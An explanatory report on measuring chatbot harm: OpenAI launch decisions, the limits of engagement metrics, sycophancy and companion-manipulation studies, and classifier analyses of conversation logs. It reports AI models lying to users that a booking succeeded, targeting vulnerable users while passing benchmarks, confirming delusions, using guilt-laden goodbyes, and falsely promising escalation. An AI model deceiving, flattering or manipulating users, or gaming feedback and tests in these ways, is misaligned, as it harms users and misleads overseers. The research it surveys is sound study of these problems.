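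OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid whatever the grader scores as flattery. The live result is more convincing because real users wrote the prompts. But OpenAI published only the relative decreases, so outsiders cannot tell how common sycophancy was before or after.

In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI added offline tests for emotional reliance and mental health. These tests made it easier to check for harms that a satisfaction rating can miss.

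### The goal of 5% more daily users

The same month, OpenAI's staff came under pressure to make ChatGPT more popular. Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt as if they had lost a friend. Just before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Even strong feelings in a group that small would barely change an average over all users.

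Turley declared a "Code Orange" in an announcement to all employees. According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Altman declared another "code red" in an internal memo that Fortune (2025) described in December. ChatGPT missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

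The growth target gave staff a reason to favour whichever candidate brought people back most often, as they had with HH. It does not show that the company would accept harm to reach it, because there are harmless ways to attract 5% more people, such as faster replies. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful.

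### Launches since the promises

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) came out in November, a few weeks after the memo. GPT-5.1 Instant, which the company described as more conversational, did slightly worse than its predecessor in offline tests of emotional reliance. The A/B tests also suggested that it was worse, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI explained that these harms were so rare and its A/B tests so small that the live measurements had "wide error bars". The company launched the model anyway, noting that it still did better than the August version. Nothing in the addendum indicates that the growth target affected the decision.

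OpenAI has since faced similar conflicts between offline and live tests. It reported them in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the August update to *GPT-5.6* (2026):

| Model | Where it did worse than its predecessor offline | What OpenAI saw in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health, emotional reliance, sexual and violent content | Emotional reliance possibly worse, mental health possibly better |
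| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm, sexual content | No increase in bad responses on self-harm |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Gore, sexual content | No increase on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm in simulated conversations, gore, sexual content | No increase on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance |

The August 2026 case is the hardest to reconcile with the promise. In long conversations with simulated users, the share of unacceptable replies about self-harm tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI launched the model after seeing no such increase in live tests, and committed to investigating the discrepancy afterwards.

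There is a case for this decision, because OpenAI deliberately made the simulated conversations difficult, so their failure rates do not represent ordinary use. The live tests had also improved since HH, because they now measured harmful replies as well as user satisfaction. But a live test can easily miss a rise in a rare harm, as OpenAI had acknowledged with GPT-5.1. The three 2026 documents give no sample sizes or error bars for their live results, so readers cannot tell whether the tests were large enough to detect a serious increase. OpenAI had promised to let proxy measurements block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and a significant drop on a self-harm test seems to be the kind of measurement it meant.

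OpenAI may have blocked other launches, but the public would probably never hear of a model that failed its review, so the published record is biased towards models that passed. The company has, however, withdrawn an update for reasons other than public complaints. In June 2025, it rolled back a version of its o4-mini model within a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

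Evidence on the other promises is mixed. None of the three 2026 documents reports a sycophancy score in its safety sections, so outsiders can no longer follow the results, though OpenAI may still run the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. This is the closest thing to an opt-in alpha phase, but partners are rarely typical users.

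OpenAI now announces many small changes. In March 2026, for example, it said an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to keep talking. Known limitations are harder to find. The release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant list only improvements, while VentureBeat reported that the model's answers still sounded stilted in Korean and Japanese.

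Some announcements also come late. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally reduced the time at a third setting, meant for harder questions, and did not restore it until 4 February. OpenAI described both changes in a February entry in its release notes.

In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Investigators could learn from such records how clearly the testers had warned about HH and how large the A/B tests behind the later launches were.

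## What engagement figures can and cannot say about harm

Users who got HH in OpenAI's A/B test came back to ChatGPT more often, and the company counted this in HH's favour. The return rate was probably accurate, but people come back to a chatbot for both good and bad reasons. The other common engagement metrics are just as ambiguous.

### Two readings of each metric

Besides ratings, return rates and session length, companies often count retries, in which a user asks for a different reply to the same message. They also estimate abandonment, the share of people who leave partway through a task. For the health chatbot, each of these changes could be good or bad news:

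| Change | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More thumbs-up | The advice is clearer | The chatbot tells people their symptoms are nothing to worry about |
| Higher return rate | People trust it with new questions | Anxious people keep asking about the same symptom |
| Longer sessions | It asks about symptoms people forgot to mention | It takes ten messages to give advice that needed two |
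| Fewer retries | The first answer is usually right | Wrong answers sound so confident that nobody asks for another |
| Fewer abandoned sessions | People understand its questions | It has stopped telling people to put down the phone and get help |

Looking at several metrics together helps a little. For example, longer sessions with more retries suggest that people are struggling to get an answer. But a combination of higher ratings, more return visits and fewer retries could come from either a more accurate chatbot or a more flattering one.

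### Faults that show up clearly

Engagement figures are good at revealing faults that appear suddenly and annoy people. Suppose 8% of the health chatbot's sessions normally end before it gives any advice, and one Tuesday the figure jumps to 20%, but only on Android phones. Medical needs don't change overnight by phone type, so an engineer would suspect that morning's software update. A burst of thumbs-down ratings in one language could also point to a fault. Someone would still have to read the conversations to find out what had gone wrong.

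Engagement figures can reveal even small faults. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes live tests at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters and other personas. Delaying replies by one second reduced the average number of messages users sent per session by 3%, and a two-second delay reduced it by 6%. Few people would complain about a one-second delay, so the company might not have learned about its effect any other way.

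A chatbot that becomes slightly more flattering with each update causes no sudden jump, and its users may have no complaints.

### How an average hides a small group

Suppose 1% of users spend 30 minutes a day with a chatbot and the other 99% spend 10. The mean is 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.2 minutes. If a new version doubles the heavy users' time to an hour and changes nothing for anyone else, the mean rises to 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.5 minutes.

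The company would probably treat this 3% increase in the mean as a mild success. The median, which is the time spent by the middle user, would not have changed. The mean would have risen by the same amount if every user had stayed 18 seconds longer.

Looking at heavy users separately also makes the change much easier to detect. If daily use varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, an A/B test needs about 40,000 users per arm to detect a rise of 0.3 minutes in the mean. Even if the standard deviation among heavy users is four times as large, about 64 of them per arm are enough to detect a 30-minute rise. The company has to identify heavy users by their use before the test, because the new version may affect who becomes one during it.

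The company would then know whose conversations to examine, but not whether the extra half hour was harmful, since some of these people might be writing novels.

### Whether people favour what harms them

Engagement is a limited guide to harm because people don't always dislike chatbots that are bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all of these posts, the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

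The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. According to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

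Across the experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, those who got approval rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher, but were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined conflicts, willingness fell by 21% and 28%. Participants in the live chats called the model objective about equally often whichever version they got, so asking users whether advice is fair may not reveal sycophancy either.

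These experiments had no neutral version, so people may have preferred the approving model partly because they disliked being told off. The live chats don't show which version misled people more, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts and didn't know who was right. Participants also only predicted whether they would return.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, without labels and in random order. The neutral model offered several perspectives without taking sides. Given a choice of which model to continue with, 54.6% of people picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, whereas people who picked the challenging model more often cited objective advice.

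The same team ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some had no chatbot, and the others discussed personal problems with one of the three models every other day. People who used the sycophantic model rated their sessions as more helpful than people who used the neutral one did. They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group, but ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

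The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so other researchers should try to repeat it. If it is real, a company that looked only at session ratings would have missed it. In a separate study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic model did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to the neutral model. That suggests some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may have come from the critical model, though the two teams asked different questions.

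*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o posed as a user of six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, used none.

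The team then had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. On average, people who received a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for another 98 seconds and sent 3.60 more messages. They didn't seem to enjoy the chat more. In a second experiment, people who had chatted for 15 minutes rated their enjoyment at 56.8 out of 100 with this hook and 57.7 without it, but they were more curious with the hook.

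Other replies kept people talking out of annoyance or politeness. After a companion described grabbing the user by the arm, one participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person again said they wanted to leave. A session-length metric counts all of these messages as engagement.

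A company might eventually detect the cruder tactics from its return rates. When 1,137 people read the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, the average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral goodbye, 70 for a needy plea and 74 for a reply that described grabbing the user's arm. The "before you go" hook averaged 43, which was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. People found the hook more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to warn others. A company would therefore be unlikely to notice the hook through complaints or lost users, even though it kept people longest.

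The experiments are less convincing as evidence of harm. An extra 82 seconds in one session does little harm, and users may have replied to the hook out of ordinary politeness, since it invited an answer and the plain farewell did not. Comparing the hook with a harmless question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder, would help to show how much of the effect came from manipulation.

### Who leaves a rating

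Few users leave ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined nine weeks of conversations with Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Users who rate responses are not a random sample, and their ratings can make quality look better or worse than it is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about 75% of ratings in data from Anthropic's Claude for October and November 2024 were thumbs-up, and warns against applying rates from this self-selected group to ordinary traffic. But *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that positive feedback is rare in the messages users write, and that later turns often contain negative feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a product whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction.

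Suppose a share q of replies are good, and users rate a good reply with probability a and a bad one with probability b. If they give a thumbs-up to every good reply they rate and a thumbs-down to every bad one, the thumbs-up share is:

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

If 90% of replies are good, and users rate 1% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, 64% of ratings are thumbs-up. If a friendlier tone makes people twice as likely to rate a good reply, that share rises to 78%, although the replies are no more accurate. Assigning users at random in an A/B test doesn't remove this bias, because the version they get affects whether they leave a rating.

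*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* builds on post-stratification, a standard remedy in which the analyst sorts conversations into groups, estimates quality within each group and averages the results, weighted by the groups' true sizes. This works if the people who leave ratings are similar to the others in their group. *Reading Between the Lines* instead analyses the sentiment of users' follow-up messages. That covers about 67% of conversations but leaves out those with only one user message, where the person may have got a perfect answer or given up.

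Both methods can improve an estimate of how satisfied users are. They don't help with people who are satisfied with bad advice.

### When the metric becomes a training target

Ratings are more useful before a developer starts training on them. Good answers tend to get good ratings, but so does flattery, and training on ratings rewards both, as it did with HH. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

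Chai was unusually open about optimising for engagement. Irvine and colleagues trained a separate scoring model to predict how users would react to a reply. The chatbot wrote several possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The team compared three scoring models with a version that had none, giving each version a different group of new users for 30 days:

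| What the scoring model predicted | Change in messages per session | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A company that chose a version by session length would have picked the one with the smallest gain in retention. The tests also didn't measure whether users were better off. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who stayed longer found the conversation captivating, but people in the farewell experiments stayed for other reasons. Still, in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues two years later, Chai had the lowest share of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them, so a company's interest in engagement is a poor predictor of that tactic.

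OpenAI trained GPT-4o on people's choices between pairs of replies as well as on thumbs ratings, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to explore how badly training on user feedback could go wrong. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model to write more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

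In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. Some simulated users wanted encouragement to do things like take drugs, and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. The average rating wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the users harmed by the model were giving it a thumbs-up.

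Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but made the model look safer on the benchmarks. When another model removed conversations with harmful replies from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

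The study used simulated users, not real people, and the researchers told them what to reward. The researchers also described the vulnerable users to the model as gullible, though the result held with other cues. The study shows that training on feedback can produce a model that targets a small group, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

### The case for return rates

About three months after it withdrew the GPT-4o update, OpenAI defended its use of return rates in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The post says the company cares less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came to do, and that less time is often "a sign it worked". OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because, it says, this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The post also argues that the company's goals align with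 its users' because people will subscribe for the long term if ChatGPT helps them.

Return rates have advantages over ratings and session length. A quick, complete answer shortens a session but may bring the person back next week. Unlike a rating, a return also tends to come after the user has had time to try the advice. Someone whose program crashes because of ChatGPT's code, for example, has a reason to switch to another system.

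Repeated use doesn't prove that a product is useful, even if useful products bring people back. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking models, people felt 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale when talking to a warm version than to a cold one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports that this benefit shrank over repeated sessions and did not improve psychosocial health, yet attachment persisted. *Living with AI Companions* also links sustained use to lower well-being, though this is only a correlation.

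Some people who used GPT-4o every day until OpenAI retired it were clearly attached to it. Fortune quotes one who wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". That person would appear in engagement figures as a returning user whether the relationship helped them, harmed them or did both.

The value of return rates as evidence depends largely on whether users can find out that the chatbot was wrong. A traveller who is given a fake booking finds out at the airport and may not use the chatbot again. If a chatbot wrongly encourages a woman to cut off her sister, she may never learn that the advice was bad, and may return because the chatbot seems to understand her. Return rates are therefore better evidence of usefulness for coding than for personal advice or companionship.

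The period over which a company counts users also matters. Most healthy people don't need a health chatbot every day, so a target for daily users would encourage the company to give them reasons to worry.

### Measures that would say more about harm

A company could ask people later how things turned out. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for well-being, recommends opt-in surveys days or weeks after a conversation. These could combine established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, with questions about the particular decision. The health chatbot might ask whether someone saw a doctor, what the doctor found and whether they regretted waiting. The paper also proposes testing whether repeated conversations increase regret, entrench a belief or deepen reliance on the chatbot.

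An opt-in survey has its own selection problem, since someone in intensive care won't answer it. The company can reduce this by inviting a random sample and trying hard to reach people who don't reply. The survey also has to offer a negative answer. OpenAI's August 2025 reminder to take a break had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Clicks on "This was helpful" would be nearly worthless as ratings, because the only other choice was to continue.

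Well-being changes slowly, so these surveys need many people. The sample-size formula for A/B tests gives 16/d² replies per arm, where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2, about the size of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, takes 400 replies per arm. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 6,400. If one person in ten replies, the company has to invite 64,000 people per arm, which is feasible for ChatGPT but not for a small app.

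*Position* suggests training models on these surveys once researchers have validated them. That could recreate the original problem, because a model might learn to persuade people that they were doing well. Keeping at least one measure of harm out of training would be safer.

Companies should report outcomes for the groups they are most worried about, such as teenagers, heavy users and people who discuss self-harm. They should choose these groups before the test. With 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, a company will get one false alarm on average even if the versions are identical. It may also have to collect sensitive information to identify the people most at risk.

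A company should be able to block a launch based on a harm metric, even if engagement rises. Because a small test can miss a real increase in harm, the company should set the largest increase it would accept and require evidence that the true increase is smaller. Suppose the current health chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of conversations and the company will accept a rise of at most 0.02 percentage points. If the new version is just as safe as the old one, the company needs about 400,000 independent conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one meets this limit.

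Common behaviours can be checked with far fewer conversations. For example, a companion app could limit manipulative replies to 1% of goodbyes. By the rule of three, finding none in 300 randomly chosen goodbyes would show with 95% confidence that the app was within the limit. At the rates De Freitas and colleagues found, each of the five apps that gave manipulative replies would probably have failed this check within the first few dozen goodbyes.

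## Searching the conversations of deployed systems

A return rate can't show whether someone came back to a chatbot because it helped or because they were anxious, but their conversations sometimes can. The company with the health chatbot could search its records for people who described an emergency and were told to wait. Staff couldn't read millions of conversations, so they would use a conversation classifier, a program that labels each conversation by whether it shows a given behaviour. Most of these classifiers are language models prompted to grade conversations.

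### How a log study works

The company draws a random sample of conversations and writes a definition of what it wants to find, such as "the user describes a symptom that needs same-day care and the chatbot suggests waiting". The classifier labels each conversation yes, no or unsure according to this definition. The company reports only totals, so no individual's messages appear in the results. It also checks the classifier's labels against labels that people give to some of the same conversations, or against users' survey answers.

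A classifier detects only the kinds of content it was built to detect. In spring 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. A user who was losing touch with reality would not have fit any of these categories.

OpenAI has also described a more open-ended search, in which language models review millions of conversations for anything that went wrong for the user. The models found problems that users complained about, problems that showed only in a change of tone, and some that "appeared to be imperceptible to human users". Such a search can reveal failures nobody had thought to define. It is less useful for measuring prevalence, because without a fixed definition two models may count different things. Users also can't confirm problems they never noticed.

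### OpenAI's study of emotional use

The largest early study of this kind ran alongside the 981-person trial by OpenAI and MIT. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before, and one researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they went in without knowing what they would find.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 classifiers. Five looked for broad themes across a whole conversation: loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. The other 20 looked for specific cues, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot calling someone "honey". To save computation, the program ran a specific classifier only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation, so conversations that the broad classifiers missed were never checked for specific cues. The team made about 36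 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 for each.

The team compared heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a control group, a random sample of people who used the mode. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on a given day joined the heavy users and stayed in that group. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the control group, and some more than twice as often.

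The researchers then examined about 6,000 heavy users who had over 80% of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered them rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few users did so in more than half of their conversations.

The top tenth here is a tenth of an already extreme group, so the finding doesn't mean that 10% of ChatGPT users have emotional conversations with it. Phang and colleagues also ranked people separately for each classifier, so the people with the most pet names in their conversations may not be the ones with the most signs of loneliness.

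Long conversations can also make heavy users look more emotional than they are. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 200, and the program labels a conversation positive if any message is flagged. If the errors are independent, a conversation of 200 messages has a 63% chance of being falsely labeled. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias. For the main ChatGPT data, they had the classifier label each conversation as a whole, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

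The survey received 4,076 replies, 2,333 from the control group and 1,743 from heavy users. The groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who used only the phone app, where the voice mode had started.

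To check the classifiers, the team compared about 400 people's survey answers with the classifiers' labels. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, for example by expressing affection or seeking support. This suggests the classifiers detected real signs of attachment, but it doesn't show how often they were wrong, because a classifier could produce many false labels and still give higher scores to people who were attached to ChatGPT. The team also tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples.

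In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. The revised analysis of the trial found no significant effect of voice on people's well-being, so the gap may mostly reflect who chooses voice and what they want to talk about. The researchers also followed heavy users over time. Most showed flat or falling rates of emotional cues, but a small group showed rising ones, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something in those people's lives was responsible.

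### Claude conversations that could mislead people

*Who's in Charge?* applied the method to 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. They mainly measured the potential for this harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did next.

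A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe:

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude validates questionable beliefs or leaves a misperception unchallenged | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information |
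| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Actions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

The model also wrote short descriptions of what had happened. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone.

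Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds of distortion were rarer. Rates varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

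Claude more often misled people by agreeing with them than by inventing facts. It used words like "CONFIRMED" to people who believed they were under surveillance, and treated coincidences as proof. It also wrote complete romantic messages for people, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users who sent these messages came back to express regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that the user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following advice won't return to say so.

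To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the user had acted against their values, partly because the classifier used expressions of regret to identify these cases.

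The high ratings are consistent with the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic advice. But the ratings don't prove that users liked the misleading part, because each one covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply.

In the rated conversations, potentially harmful behaviour became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June, when new Claude models came out. However, as models improve, fewer people may leave a rating to complain about simple mistakes, so emotional conversations could make up a larger share of the rated conversations even if they are no more common overall.

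More than 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is weak evidence that its "severe" label, on which the 0.076% depends, is accurate. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every conversation that people rated as none, mild or moderate. The classifier for detecting users who treat Claude as an authority also flagged people who did the opposite and made Claude call them "Master". *Who's in Charge?* warns against treating its rates as precise.

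### Nineteen people who reported harm

A random sample of traffic contains few serious cases and usually only one conversation from each. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses long chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, supplied by the users or their families. Some participants came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and journalists had already investigated several of the cases. The histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One participant had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

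The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A Gemini model then scored each message from 0 to 10 for how well it matched each code. The team set the minimum score for a match at 7 for most codes and 9 for those about self-harm and violence, accepting more missed cases to reduce false positives.

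The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. Users showed signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. Many believed they had made scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, or had awakened a conscious AI.

All 19 logs contained delusions because the team excluded logs that didn't. The study also didn't compare them with logs from ordinary users, so it is hard to know how unusual some of the other behaviour was. For example, the chatbots summarised what the user had just said in 36.3% of their messages, which the study counted as a form of sycophancy, but they may do this nearly as often when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet.

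Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest as after a message that did not. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely to declare their love. The same objection applies to their finding about chatbots that claim to be sentient.

Some of the chatbots' replies to people in crisis are alarming, whatever the cause. The researchers confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%, about seven cases. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases, according to the introduction and a chart, though the main text gives 17%. That 17% may be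 the chart's figure for discouraging violence, 16.7%, used by mistake.

The model agreed with the majority of human raters almost as much as the raters agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the first figure was 0.566 and the second was 0.613. The model's agreement with people varied a lot by label. It was only 0.08 for whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, so results that depend on that label are very unreliable.

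Researchers can also find failures by reading a single user's log. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, analysed a log of more than a million words from Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced over nearly a month that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely said it would "escalate this conversation internally" for OpenAI to review. A classifier looking only for signs of distress in users might have missed this false claim.

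### Why most flags can be wrong

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. It used "attachment" to mean an exclusive bond with ChatGPT at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. With 800 million weekly users, these shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates are not diagnoses, because OpenAI based them only on people's conversations.

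OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.076% in Anthropic's study measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of a mental health emergency, whatever the model replied, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, whether or not the user was unwell.

Such rare conditions are hard to detect reliably. Suppose a share p of users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier correctly flags a share s of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else (its false-positive rate). The share of its flags that are correct is:

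sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

In a million users, a prevalence of 0.07% means that 700 show signs. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 630 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags 999 of the other 999,300 users, so about 39% of its flags are correct. If the rate is 1%, which most people would consider very good, it wrongly flags 9,993 users, and only 6% of its flags are correct.

False flags also inflate the estimate of prevalence. In the first example the classifier flags 0.163% of users, more than twice the true share. Researchers can correct for this if they know its error rates:

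true prevalence = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

The correction is very sensitive to f. If researchers know only that the false-positive rate is between 0.05% and 0.15%, the same 0.163% is consistent with a true prevalence from 0.014% to 0.13%. Narrowing the range for f takes a lot of checking. By the rule of three, researchers could say with 95% confidence that a classifier's false-positive rate was below 0.1% only if it made no false flags among 3,000 people without signs. Moore and colleagues, by comparison, checked ten random messages per code and ten that the model had flagged.

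An estimate with a fixed bias could still show whether distress was becoming more or less common, as long as the classifier and the mix of users stayed the same. But OpenAI published its statistics without historical comparisons, which DT Next's *Moral hazard* criticizes, so readers couldn't see the trend.

Human review removes many false flags. Moore and colleagues read every message that their model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and upheld 69 of 81 suicide flags and 82 of 133 violence flags. A smaller share of flags would probably be correct in ordinary traffic, where such messages are rarer. If suicidal messages had been a tenth as common and the model had made the same 12 false flags, only about 37% of its suicide flags would have been correct. Reviewing flags also doesn't find messages that the classifier missed, such as those that use euphemisms for suicide.

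ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so the better of the two imaginary classifiers would flag about 1.3 million people a week. If one reviewer could check 100 people a day, five days a week, OpenAI would need about 2,600 reviewers to check everyone flagged. OpenAI could reduce that number by setting a stricter threshold, but the classifier would then miss more people who needed help.

OpenAI's actual team seems to be far smaller. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report on missed warnings. Such a failure can happen because a classifier misses a conversation, a reviewer gets to it late, or nobody sends the alert, so better classifiers alone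 may not prevent it.

### Life outside the chat

Suppose the health chatbot tells a man with chest pain that he can wait, and the conversation ends there. The log would look the same whether he went to hospital anyway or died.

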